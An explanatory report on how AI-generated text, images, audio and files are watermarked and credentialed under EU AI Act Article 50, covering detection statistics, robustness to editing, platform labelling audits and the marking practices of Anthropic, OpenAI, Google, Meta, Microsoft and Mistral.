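The detector has to decide whether the average in front of it is too high to be luck. The average of *n* coin flips typically strays from 0.5 by about 0.5/√*n*, and the statistic *z* expresses the observed excess in units of that typical error:

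*z* = (average − 0.5) / (0.5/√*n*)

For marked text the excess is 0.1, so *z* averages 0.2√*n*, which is 2.8 at 200 tokens and 4.0 at 400. Unmarked text has a *z* above 2.33 only 1% of the time, so a detector that flags text above 2.33 has a false-positive rate of 1%.

An average of 2.8 does not mean that the detector catches every marked text of 200 tokens. Some are unlucky and fall below the threshold. Using the normal approximation, the detector flags about 69% of them at 200 tokens and 95% at 400. The same calculation for weaker signals shows how fast detection deteriorates:

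| Average score of marked text | Flagged at 200 tokens | Flagged at 400 tokens | Length at which half are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 69% | 95% | about 135 tokens |
| 0.55 | 18% | 37% | about 540 tokens |
| 0.52 | 4% | 6% | about 3,400 tokens |
| 0.505 | 1% | 2% | about 54,000 tokens |

Halving the signal quadruples the length of text needed for detection. In the last row, where one token has a 99% probability at every step, the detector flags marked text hardly more often than unmarked text.

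The threshold is also a choice. Kirchenbauer and colleagues consider a threshold of *z* = 4, which unmarked text exceeds about three times in 100,000. A text of 16 tokens could reach it only if every token were green. In the simplified example, about half of marked texts would fall short at 400 tokens.

All of this assumes that the scores are independent. A repeated phrase produces the same scores each time, which can cause a detector to flag text that has no watermark. Sander and colleagues therefore count each combination of a token and the tokens before it only once. A company that skips this step could advertise a 1% false-positive rate and have a higher one in practice. Some detectors can also return more than a yes or no. The one for SynthID-Text can return "uncertain", as the blog post *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (2026) describes.

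### What the developers have measured

OpenAI has published detection rates for the textGrain watermark at a target false-positive rate of 1%. In text about psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). OpenAI describes the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower".

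These figures are close to the simplified example at 400 tokens and better at 200. They improve less between 200 and 400 tokens than the square-root rule predicts, most likely because real passages differ. Some leave the model plenty of freedom in choosing words, so the watermark is easy to detect even when they are short, while in others it remains hard to detect at twice the length.

Psychology text suits watermarking because it is ordinary prose, with many ways to say the same thing. Even so, the detector misses one in five passages at 200 tokens. The transparency code sets no threshold for reliability, so this may well meet the basic level its drafters expected at that length.

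Editing reduces the rates much further. According to 樊, OpenAI's detection rate for 400-token texts fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced 10% of the words, and to 17% when they replaced 25%. The initial 92% differs slightly from the 95% for psychology, presumably because the editing test used other texts.

The numbers behind each score depend partly on the preceding tokens, so changing one word also spoils the scores of the next few, which may help explain the size of these losses. Without this effect, changing 10% of the words would leave 90% of the signal, and the simplified example would still flag 90% of the texts. If each score depends on the three tokens before it, about 66% of the signal survives when 10% of the words change, and 32% when a quarter do. The detection rates in the simplified example would then be about 62% and 14%, close to OpenAI's 66% and 17%. textGrain may use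 a different number of preceding tokens, so the match could be partly luck, but it suggests that a steep fall is normal for this type of watermark and not a defect of OpenAI's.

Robustness should therefore be measured for a particular length, type of text and amount of editing. The claim that a watermark "survives light editing" could refer to the 66% result or a much better one. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* is fairly open about this, describing text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations".

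Other developers report higher detection rates. Sander and colleagues at Meta tested several schemes on 200-token answers from Qwen3.5-9B, a model whose parameters anyone can download, with a stricter false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their detectors found 89% of the answers marked with SynthID-Text, 89% with textGrain and 91% with Meta's own TextSeal2. The margins of error are two to four percentage points, so the three schemes are effectively tied. Meta's detection rate for textGrain was higher than OpenAI's own despite the stricter threshold, but the two tests used different models, questions and watermark strengths.

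The schemes no longer tied when Meta's researchers turned on speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. Detection fell to 50% for SynthID-Text and 67% for textGrain, against 89% for TextSeal2. textGrain's own method for speculative decoding reached 84% but slowed generation somewhat. Meta decided how to adapt its competitors' schemes, and Google may adapt SynthID-Text better in its own products. Still, a watermark's detection rate in the laboratory may not hold in a product that generates text differently.

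Mistral published another comparison on 2 December 2026. Its scheme, Keyrings, detected 91–95% of marked responses at 256 tokens with a 0.1% false-positive rate, more than SynthID-Text, textGrain or TextSeal2 did. OpenAI reported that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other approaches it tested, including SynthID-Text, but published no figures for that comparison. Three developers have compared the main schemes, and none found a competitor's scheme better than its own. The comparisons show that several schemes work on unedited prose, but they are much less useful for ranking the schemes.

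### What a flag on one text is worth

A false-positive rate of 1% sounds as though a flagged text must be marked with 99% certainty. That is a mistake, because the answer also depends on how common marked texts are among those that someone checks. Take 10,000 passages of 200 tokens, and use OpenAI's detection rate of 80% together with its 1% target:

| Passages that carry the mark | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Chance that a flagged passage carries the mark |
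|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 90 | 90% |
| 100 | 80 | 99 | 45% |
| 10 | 8 | 100 | 7% |

In every row, a flag multiplies the odds that a passage carries the mark by 80 (80% divided by 1%). That is strong evidence, but it is not enough on its own if the odds were low before the test. When only one passage in a hundred carries the mark, more than half of all flags are wrong. If the marked passages are 400 tokens long and someone has replaced a quarter of the words, the chance in the third row drops to 15%.

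A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more marked text. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simplified detector would flag about 39% of marked texts at 200 tokens, down from 69% at a rate of 1%. A platform that sorts millions of posts and a university that might expel a student probably need different thresholds. A university that checks 300 essays at a 1% rate should expect to wrongly flag about three if none of its students used AI.

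A correct flag also does not prove that a machine wrote the text. Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content* calls a detected mark "not fully conclusive". For example, when people use Claude to proofread or translate their own work, the output can carry a mark even though the ideas are theirs. OpenAI warns that its watermark cannot show how much of a text a human wrote, who owns the text, which account produced it or whether it is true. Li considers a watermark a reason to check further, not a basis for a final judgment.

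The absence of a flag is even weaker evidence of a text's origin. The text may be too short, too constrained in its wording or too heavily edited for the detector to find a watermark, or it may come from another company's model, whose watermark this detector cannot read.

### The study for the Commission

In May 2026, the European Commission published an independent assessment of these techniques that it had paid for, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026). Puccetti, a researcher at Italy's National Research Council, finished the manuscript in January, before OpenAI had released any figures for textGrain. The study covers five approaches: watermarks, metadata, logging, detection of AI style in unmarked text, and what Puccetti calls structural marking, which the study recommends for models whose parameters anyone can download.

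The study assesses them against five criteria. Effectiveness, robustness and interoperability mean much the same as in the Commission's later guidelines. Accessibility, which comes from Article 50(5), is how easily people can check a text and understand the result. Reliability is broader than in the guidelines because it covers how hard the mark is to learn and forge, as well as how consistently a technique works across different uses.

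Puccetti finds that the main conflict is between making watermarks survive editing and preventing forgery. A watermark that survives heavy editing also survives when someone changes a harmless answer into a malicious one, and the altered text still points to the provider. Signed metadata is practically impossible to forge, but it only fits into certain file formats and is easy to lose. Using both, as the transparency code requires for text in files, helps but does not fully resolve the conflict, because a text can lose its metadata and keep its watermark. A false-positive rate measured on ordinary human writing does not include such forgeries.

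Puccetti finds that no approach meets all the criteria, although they come close to meeting effectiveness, robustness and reliability individually. All of them can be made accessible, but none can be interoperable unless providers agree among themselves and with the authorities. In one scenario in the study, a trusted authority would run a central verifier as a public service. It would check a text for metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to each participating provider's detector. In another scenario, several trusted third parties would offer the same service with less standardisation.

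The study recommends metadata and watermarks as the main techniques for general-purpose text generation, with logging and style-based detection as possible additions. It suggests watermarks for product-specific assistants, and metadata as the preferred option for sensitive documents such as AI-generated medical reports. It finds that running these techniques takes few resources compared with generating the text and does not significantly lower the text's quality.

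Puccetti concludes that current techniques are "effective, robust and reliable although they still suffer from few weaknesses". That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of them meets all the requirements, and OpenAI's later figures make it look too optimistic for free-form text. A detection rate of 17% after moderate editing is more than a small weakness. A watermark with that rate could still satisfy Article 50(2), which requires only what is technically feasible, if no competing watermark does better on the same test.

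## How images, audio, video and files are marked

A picture, a recording or a PDF can carry both marks that the transparency code requires: signed metadata stored in the file and a watermark in the content itself. A screenshot removes the metadata. The watermark often survives, but it holds very little information.

### What a Content Credential records

The usual form of signed metadata is the Content Credential. Its specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that grew out of projects at Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes the parts, which an image generator's software puts together roughly as follows:

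1. It writes a set of assertions, which are statements about the file. For an AI image they can include the fact that a model created it, the name of the tool and the time.
2. It calculates a hash of the file, a short code that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. This hash becomes another assertion and ties the credential to one particular file.
3. It lists the hashes of all the assertions in a single record, the claim.
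4. It signs the claim with a private key. A certificate, similar to those that secure websites use, links the key to the company.
5. It packs the assertions, claim and signature into a manifest and stores this in the file. JPEG images, MP4 videos, WAV recordings and PDF documents all have room for one.

imgkey's *Hard bindings vs soft bindings* explains that the hash in step 2 has to leave out the manifest, because storing the manifest in the file would otherwise change the hash.

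A checker goes through the same parts in a fixed order. It finds the latest manifest, verifies the signature and time-stamp, and checks whether the certificate has been revoked. It then recalculates the hashes of the assertions. If the image contains earlier files, such as a photo the user edited with AI, it checks their credentials too. Finally, it recalculates the hash of the image. If someone has brightened the picture and left the old manifest in place, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

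A valid credential therefore shows who signed the file and that the protected part hasn't changed since, but not that the picture is true. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) stress in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report, that whether to believe the picture depends on how far the viewer trusts the signer. The protected part also may not be the whole file. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticises C2PA because the hash can leave out an "exclusion range", where a checker will not notice changes. That is a serious objection if a newspaper wants to prove that a photograph is genuine. For AI output, the bigger problem is that a person who wants to pass off a generated picture as real can just delete the credential.

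Manifests are often deleted by accident. A screenshot is a new file that records only what is on the screen, so it doesn't include the original's manifest. A program that doesn't support C2PA may drop the manifest when it saves or converts a picture. Social platforms often strip metadata to save bandwidth and protect privacy, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists "most upload paths" among the ways that credentials disappear. Text copied out of a PDF also loses the credential.

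Checkers can infer almost nothing from a missing credential, because many files never had one. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that checkers could deter people from removing credentials only by treating files without them as suspicious, which would require genuine photographs to carry credentials too. Cameras have only started to add them. Leica sold the first consumer model with the feature in October 2023, and Young and colleagues conclude that a signature from a conventional offline camera cannot give high confidence unless the device has secure hardware.

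### Watermarks in pixels and sound

A watermark stays in the content when the file format changes. The simplest kind alters the last binary digit of a pixel's brightness. Nobody can see this difference of one step out of 256, but compression easily destroys it.

A textbook scheme shows why a picture has so much more room for a mark than a paragraph. Suppose a secret key assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel, and the software makes each pixel one step brighter or darker accordingly. The detector takes each pixel's distance from the average brightness, multiplies it by that pixel's +1 or −1, and adds up the results. In an unmarked picture they cancel out, apart from chance. In a marked picture each pixel adds 1 on average. For *n* pixels whose brightness typically strays from the average by *s* steps, the statistic *z* from the earlier text example is

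*z* = √*n* / *s*

With a million pixels and *s* = 50, *z* is 20, compared with 2.8 for 200 tokens of text. Even if someone crops away three quarters of the picture, *z* is still 10.

That assumes the detector can match the remaining pixels to their original positions. If the crop shifts the picture by one pixel and the detector does not correct for it, the match is no better than chance. Compression also tends to discard such fine detail. More robust schemes hide the signal in the broader patterns that compression keeps, or use a neural network trained to insert it.

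Developers can also add the mark during generation. Many image models start with random noise and gradually turn it into a picture, so the developer can plant a pattern in that initial noise. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (2025), a survey of the field, describes marking during generation as more secure than adding a mark to the finished image. As with text, this method requires access to the model.

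Audio can also carry a mark, made of inaudible changes spread over the recording. A short clip, like a short text, holds less evidence for a detector to find. OpenAI warns that its detector may miss the mark in a clip that is too short or heavily modified. A video can carry a mark in its frames, its soundtrack or both.

Watermarks usually hold much less information than credentials, sometimes only a reference number. OpenAI says it uses both on images because metadata can carry more detail and the watermark may last longer. Young and colleagues propose linking the two. The watermark would contain an identifier, which a checker could use to fetch a copy of the credential from a database if the file has lost its own. They consider this the most promising way to get reliable results, although somebody has to run the database. Their report comes from Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and so is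 hardly a neutral judge of the standard, but the report openly discusses the weaknesses. They reject fingerprints for this purpose because matching them is too uncertain and expensive at scale, and would keep them for manual investigations.

### One picture on its way to a viewer

Suppose someone generates a realistic picture of a flooded railway station and the tool adds both marks. Several people then pass the picture on before a stranger sees it on a social platform.

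| What happens to the picture | Content Credential | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| The user downloads the original file | Intact | Intact |
| The user crops it in a program that ignores C2PA | Lost, or no longer matches the picture | Often survives, but a heavy crop can destroy it |
| The platform compresses it and strips the metadata | Lost | Usually survives, unless compression is heavy |
| A viewer takes a screenshot and posts it again | Lost | Often survives |
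| Someone photographs the screen | Lost | May fail |

Cases like the one in the last row have already occurred. The EBU, the association of European public broadcasters, found that Google's detector missed a Google AI image when it was photographed on a screen (EBU, 2026). It also cites a Reuters analysis from July 2026, in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's own images after they were cropped. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that the watermark should survive common edits, though not necessarily a heavy crop.

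Even an intact mark informs viewers only if the platform detects it and shows a label, or if they upload the picture to a detector themselves. To choose a detector, they would first have to guess which company made the picture. Google and OpenAI both use Google's SynthID watermark for images, but OpenAI's public detector is not designed to find other companies' output, and EBU describes the same limit for Google's detector.

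An attacker can also use a public detector to keep altering a picture until the tool no longer detects the mark. Because of this risk, Young and colleagues recommend extra safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before companies open their detectors to everyone. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photo of the flooded station could also have an AI tool change a small detail, and then point to the resulting AI mark. For such cases, the Microsoft report suggests that checking sites show which part of the picture was edited.

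### What platforms do with the marks

In the autumn of 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, labelling 55% of the posts it received. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators, and TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool.

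The next audit, Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, appeared in March 2026 and used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that had not improved since the autumn.

IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) traces many of these failures to platforms that looked for the wrong kind of metadata, rather than to lost marks. Meta's generator wrote an "AI-generated" entry into ordinary, unsigned photo metadata, while OpenAI and Google put theirs in a C2PA manifest. LinkedIn read only the manifests, so it recognised everything from OpenAI and Google but nothing from Meta. Pinterest read both kinds but could not interpret Google's more complex version of C2PA. Each platform missed one of the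 three generators, which probably explains why both scored 67%.

IPTC recommends that generators write the information in both places. This would take little effort and would help with platforms that read only one of them. It would not help when a platform reads a credential but doesn't show users the result, which Adobe's Andy Parsons told Indicator sometimes happens. Article 50 places no duty on platforms that merely pass on content, so a provider can mark every image properly and still have no control over whether anyone sees a label.

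### Fifty image generators before the duty applied

The most detailed count of marking by generators dates from more than a year before Article 50 took effect. In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) examined 50 image generators and judged machine-readable marking adequate in 38% and deepfake labelling adequate in 8%.

The 50 systems fall into four groups. Ten are free generators from companies that run their own models, taken from the top results of a Google search for "AI image generation". The same search on Google and in Apple's App Store produced 30 more, of which 15 use another company's model through a paid connection (an API) and 15 are sold under their own brand without naming the model. The last ten came from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Five of these are popular models with a built-in test page,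 and five are trending apps. The sample reflects what a person looking for a generator would find, which is not quite the same as the 50 most used.

The researchers made at least two images with each system. One prompt was "A PhD student". The other was for a deepfake photograph of Donald Trump in a McDonald's or, if the system refused, of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They searched the files for metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and C2PA's checking tool, and read each system's documentation and any public code.

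| Type of system | Tested | Machine-readable mark | Automatic visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own model | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Another company's model through an API | 15 | 6 | 1 |
| Hosted on Hugging Face | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| Own brand, model not named | 15 | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 50 | 19 | 4 |

The bar for "adequate" marking was low. A system passed if the researchers found a mark or if its documentation mentioned one. Five of the 19 that passed had a watermark in only some of their images. Twelve systems used metadata, but only five of those used C2PA. Six relied on unsigned metadata alone, which Rijsbosch and colleagues doubt is robust enough for the AI Act. Eight had an invisible watermark. Google's Gemini was the only system recorded with both metadata and a watermark, and its metadata was not C2PA. The study therefore found none of the 50 systems with the combination of signed metadata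 and watermark that the transparency code now requires. Some may have had watermarks that the researchers could not detect, and a few images may have lost metadata because the system had no download button.

Control over the model clearly mattered to whether companies marked their images, since eight of the ten with their own models did so. Company size probably mattered too, as three of the six marked systems in the API group belonged to Microsoft, Canva and Mistral. Stability AI and Black Forest Labs used an open-source watermark in some of their models, but the researchers could not find it in many of the products built on those models. None of the five test pages on Hugging Face produced a detectable mark.

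The 8% figure for deepfake labels needs more caution. It covers the four systems that automatically put a visible label in the image. Another five offered a label that users could switch off or pay to remove. Rijsbosch and colleagues included these in an October 2025 revision, which gives 18% and describes the results as unchanged. *Missing the Mark* (2026), the journal version, also gives 18%. Both figures are based on the assumption that the company offering the generator is also the deployer. The labelling duty usually falls on the professional user instead, so a company whose generator adds no visible label is not necessarily breaking the law.

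### The first audit after August 2026

Ten days after the duty began, Indicator and WITNESS published an audit of public detectors at 13 companies. Most of the companies had tools with at least a million users, the threshold in a Californian law that took effect on the same day. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Adobe and Midjourney, as well as specialists in AI avatars and audio. According to Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools*, seven of the 13 appeared to have no dedicated public detector. The auditors ran 243 tests on the detectors they found, and only one recognised all the images from its own company's generator.

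Indicator saw the seven missing detectors as an apparent breach of current law. That may be right for California, whose rules applied immediately. In the EU, the grace period for older generators was still running, so the audit could not establish that their providers had broken Article 50(2). The audit also cannot be compared with the 2025 study to see whether marking became more common, because that study counted a mark as adequate even if the public could not check it.

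## What the major developers have done to mark their output

Anthropic and OpenAI have published detailed accounts of how they mark AI-generated content, and their choices differ on several important points. There is less evidence on Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, which also signed the transparency code, and it comes mostly from press reports and research papers. The same is true of SpaceXAI and DeepSeek, which were not on the list of signatories in November.

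### The announcements from June to December 2026

OpenAI started with images, attaching Content Credentials to those from its DALL·E 3 generator from 2024. On 19 May 2026 it added Google's SynthID watermark and opened a preview of a public checking tool (OpenAI, *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem*, 2026). On 11 June, the day after the final text of the transparency code came out, OpenAI announced its support in *Supporting Europe’s work in ensuring a trustworthy AI ecosystem* (2026), which listed marks for images only.

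On 31 July, two days before Article 50 began to apply, OpenAI extended the watermark to audio, but not to text. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published the same day, said the company was working on text "as standards and tooling continue to mature". An OpenAI help page from August repeated the goal without giving a date for it.

Anthropic signed the code in July and concentrated on text, which is most of what Claude produces. By 11 August it had promised on its support page that new models would mark their output from the first day, according to the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026). On 14 August Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) still referred to "future Claude models", although The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* described marking as already under way. Anthropic planned to add older models over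 the following months and to offer a detector "soon".

Anthropic's promise to mark every new model from launch may go further than the Act requires. The Act's grace period depends on when a system came onto the market, and the Claude chatbot was on sale long before August. The Commission's guidelines leave open whether a new model in an older chatbot also gets the grace period, so Anthropic could have tried to argue that it had until December to mark new models.

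OpenAI announced its text watermark on 5 October, 58 days before the grace period ended. Mistral published its scheme, Keyrings, on 2 December, the day the grace period ended. By early December, Anthropic's support page listed 19 Claude models as marked, including models from before August.

### Which text carries a mark

The two detailed accounts compare as follows:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
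| Text in its own products | All text from the 19 listed models | "Eligible" text from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex |
| Region | Worldwide | EU only |
| Text sold through the API | Marked by default | Unmarked unless the customer switches marking on, and only for some models |
| Text sold through cloud partners | Marked on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry | In preparation in October |
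| Images | Content Credentials | Content Credentials and SynthID watermark |
| Audio | Claude does not generate audio itself | SynthID watermark |
| Text detector | Private preview for eligible organisations | Approved organisations only |
| Image and file detector | Free public checker for credentials | Public web tool and API |

Rijo reports that OpenAI's watermark covers eligible text for users on all plans in the EU, but that OpenAI named neither the criteria for eligibility nor the API models that support the watermark. The word "eligible" could exclude a great deal of text, or very little, such as short answers and source code, which need no mark under the Commission's guidelines and the code anyway.

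Anthropic says that text from Claude Opus 3, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 may not reliably carry the watermark when someone changes the temperature, top_p or top_k setting. All three settings affect how the model chooses the next token. Temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest tokens, while top_p and top_k exclude unlikely ones.

The tournament example from the section on text watermarks shows why such settings could matter. Suppose the model chooses between two words with probabilities of 72% and 28%. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes these to about 87% and 13%. The average score of the chosen word after one round drops from 0.60 to about 0.56, and the simplified detector needs about 420 tokens instead of 135 to catch half of the marked texts. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most likely word, so the key has no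 effect on the choice.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Anthropic's warning covers every non-default value, and a higher temperature would make the watermark stronger. The same arithmetic would apply to the 13 models without a warning. Perhaps the older models run on software that applies the watermark properly only in its standard configuration, but Anthropic gives no reason.

The warning matters mainly to firms that build on these models. A firm that runs a customer-service chatbot on Haiku 4.5 may lower the temperature to make the answers more consistent. The firm is still responsible for the mark on those answers, so the default settings or a newer model would be safer.

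### Worldwide marking and EU-only marking

Anthropic explains in its August article that it marks output worldwide because it does not yet have a "durable way to scope it by region", and that it will keep evaluating other approaches. It may therefore limit the watermark to the EU later. OpenAI chose a regional launch and told users that this gave it "room to learn from real-world use and feedback", as Rijo reports.

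Marking text only for users in the EU misses text that is generated elsewhere and read there. Suppose a copywriter in New York uses ChatGPT to write a brochure for a hotel in Lisbon. The brochure would presumably not carry OpenAI's regional watermark, although people in the EU will read it. One brochure may well count as incidental use, which creates no duty for the provider. But ChatGPT has so many users that a regulator could argue that such text reaches the EU regularly and foreseeably.

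Worldwide marking avoids this problem but also watermarks text that no EU rule covers. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that many people objected to Anthropic's plan. Some feared that Claude would write worse, but experts rejected this claim, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026).

Anthropic's answer relies partly on internal tests, for which the article gives no figures, and partly on Google's research. Google DeepMind gave watermarked answers to some Gemini users and found no statistically significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a separate study, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality. These results are decent evidence that ordinary users don't notice the watermark, but weaker evidence about Claude, because Anthropic uses its own version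 of the method on different models.

### Why OpenAI can leave API text unmarked

Text from OpenAI's API is unmarked by default, and the legal argument for this depends on the difference between a model and a system.

ChatGPT and Codex are OpenAI's own systems, so OpenAI has to mark their output. If the software firm from the earlier example builds its travel chatbot on OpenAI's API, the firm has to mark the chatbot's answers, because OpenAI sells it only access to a model.

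OpenAI's guidance fits this reading. It describes the API option as a way for customers to "decide how watermarking fits their transparency obligations". OpenAI's help page *EU AI Act* also makes customers responsible for working out which legal duties apply to them.

This seems correct as an account of the law, but it works less well in practice, because the firm with the duty depends on OpenAI for a way to mark its text. The travel chatbot firm has to know that Article 50 applies to it, find the setting and use a supported model. If its model is not supported, it must switch to one that is, or process the text again to add a mark. A firm that has never heard of Article 50 will probably leave the setting alone, and its chatbot's answers will stay unmarked.

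A firm that builds a product on Anthropic's model would get marked text without asking for it. Anthropic signed the code as a provider of both models and systems, so its commitments also cover the model it sells to others. It still advises customers to assess for themselves what Article 50 requires of their products. OpenAI's July statement promised marking for "OpenAI's systems", which is consistent with signing only as a system provider, but the wording is too vague to confirm this.

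The legal distinction allows OpenAI to leave API text unmarked, but it doesn't explain why the company does so. The law treats text and images from the API alike, yet the images carry both marks automatically. OpenAI has presented the image marks as an advantage to customers, who can pass them on "without additional investment". The more likely reason is that OpenAI trusts its text watermark less than its image marks. That would match its description of the text technology as early and limited, and its decision not to make text marking a worldwide default.

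### Marking more than the law requires

Claude also marks some content that the EU rules exempt. *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* (Stan, 2026) objects that Claude marks text it has only proofread, while a publisher can print an article written entirely by AI without a label. *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (Axios, 2026) raises a similar concern about press officers who use Claude to tidy up a press release they wrote themselves.

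Two days after the Axios report, Anthropic replied that the watermark exists only in words Claude chooses, so a text in which Claude corrects a few commas may contain too little of it to detect. This argument is convincing for light corrections to plain text, where Claude chooses almost none of the words. It is weaker for files, because Claude can attach a Content Credential to a file it has only converted or corrected, and the credential is just as easy to read whether Claude changed one comma or wrote the whole document.

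Translations carry the full text watermark because Claude chooses every word, and comments in computer code can also carry it. The Commission's guidelines exempt both, treating translation as a minor alteration. Anthropic marks everything the model writes because this is simpler than sorting exempt tasks from the rest. As a result, people who translate their own work with Claude may later have to explain why it tests positive for the watermark.

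Stan's point about the unlabelled article is accurate but concerns the publisher's duty to label, not the chatbot provider's duty to mark the text.

### Images, audio and files

OpenAI says it marks images with signed metadata and a watermark, which matches the code's basic requirement of two layers. It describes only one layer for audio. The table in its August help page lists a SynthID watermark for sound but no Content Credential, and its developer documentation, *Content provenance*, offers a credential check only for images. The August table has no entry for video, although OpenAI had earlier added credentials to the output of Sora, its video generator.

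Anthropic describes only one layer of marking for images, a credential that Claude attaches to supported files such as PNG, JPEG and SVG. Anthropic mentions no watermark in the pixels, and the August article stresses that the picture itself does not change. A screenshot would therefore carry no mark.

The code normally requires both layers for images and audio but lets signatories use only one if they justify it, so neither company is necessarily breaking its commitments. But neither company explains the missing layer in its account, and going by the August article's own description, credentials seem unlikely to work as well as a watermark after a screenshot.

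Claude's credentials appear only on services that offer its file tools. Anthropic lists these services as its own apps, its API, the version of its platform on AWS, and Microsoft Foundry. A firm that uses Claude through Google Cloud gets watermarked text but has to create and sign its own files.

OpenAI warns that some of its output has no mark. Marking varies by product, model, file type and export method, and content from older models may have no detectable signal.

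### Who can check for the marks

Anyone can upload an image or a short audio file to OpenAI's web tool. Developers can send the same kinds of files through an API, which accepts files of up to 50 megabytes and 60 seconds of sound, so longer recordings must be split first. For images, the API returns separate results for the credential and the watermark, which meets the code's requirement that detectors show what a result is based on. The credential counts as detected only if it is valid, names OpenAI as the issuer and records that AI generated the image.

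OpenAI strictly limits how many requests a customer can send, and organisations have to apply to send more. The code entitles journalists, fact-checkers and researchers to submit any number of requests. OpenAI may approve all of them, but in its documentation it promises only to review each application.

Text detectors are much less accessible. Anthropic offers its detector to regulators, law enforcement, media organisations, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and EU civil society groups, but they must request access. It also gives access to selected companies that need to check Claude's output to meet their own duties under the Act. OpenAI decides who gets access case by case. Its documentation gives AI research and academic institutions as examples of organisations it approves, so a newspaper may not know whether it qualifies until it applies.

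OpenAI keeps the text detector off the public web because of the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The concern is fair, since a teacher who pastes in an essay and gets a yes-or-no answer could do real harm. But the restriction leaves the public with no way to check text for the watermark. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, calls the result "Machine-Only Transparency", because a provider can satisfy Article 50(2) while the person looking at the content learns nothing. The term is fair for a copied chatbot answer but goes too far for images, which anyone can check with the public tools.

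The restrictions also cause a problem for customers. If the travel chatbot firm switches on OpenAI's watermark, it needs a detector to confirm that the mark is there. Anthropic recognises this need in its arrangement for selected companies. It is unclear whether OpenAI would treat such a firm as an expert organisation.

### Google, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral

Google appears to have marked text before the law required it. Google DeepMind reported the experiment with Gemini users in a 2024 paper. InfoQ (2026), a news site for software developers, reports that Google has built SynthID into the systems that run Gemini and released the text watermark as open source. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, says Google marks most of its AI-generated text, images, audio and video.

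These reports agree on the types of content. A comparison by United Nations University does too, but it relies on trade coverage and so adds little independent support. The word "most" also leaves room for exceptions. None of the three reports establishes whether text from Google's API is marked by default, which is where Anthropic and OpenAI differ most.

There is better evidence that Meta marks images than that it marks text. According to InfoQ, Meta now applies C2PA metadata to AI-generated media, which would improve on the unsigned metadata that IPTC found earlier in its images. Meta also has an image watermark and a preview of a detector, but the detector missed some cropped images from Meta in the Reuters test. Meta's researchers have built a text watermark and tested it on another company's model, but this does not show that Meta's chatbot uses it.

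Mistral published Keyrings on the day of the deadline, which shows that it had a working method, but a customer would still need to know which products and models use it, and since when. In the 2025 study of 50 systems, Mistral was among the companies whose image generators used some kind of machine-readable mark.

Microsoft both offers its own AI products and hosts other companies' models. When a customer uses Claude through Microsoft Foundry, the text carries Anthropic's watermark because Anthropic chose to mark text inside the model. This doesn't show whether Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot, marks its text. The 2025 study found that Microsoft's image generator, like Mistral's, marked its output. By signing the code, Microsoft committed to watermarking long text answers from systems it provides, but the signature alone doesn't show which of those systems did so on 2 December.

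| Developer | Best evidence of marking | Main open question |
|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID on Gemini text, images, audio and video | Is API text marked by default? |
| Meta | Credentials and a watermark on images | Does its chatbot mark text? |
| Microsoft | Claude's watermark in Foundry, a mark on its own images in 2025 | Does Copilot mark text? |
| Mistral | Keyrings published, a mark on its images in 2025 | Which products use Keyrings? |

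### Developers outside the code

The law firm Paul Weiss notes that non-signatories have to justify their own marking measures to the authorities. This applies to SpaceXAI and DeepSeek if they offer their chatbots in the EU.

There is little evidence on whether SpaceXAI marks the output of its chatbot, Grok. In a column it updated in November, the Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026) describes Grok as slower than some rivals to mark text. The column does not show whether SpaceXAI had added a text watermark by December, and it does not cover Grok's images.

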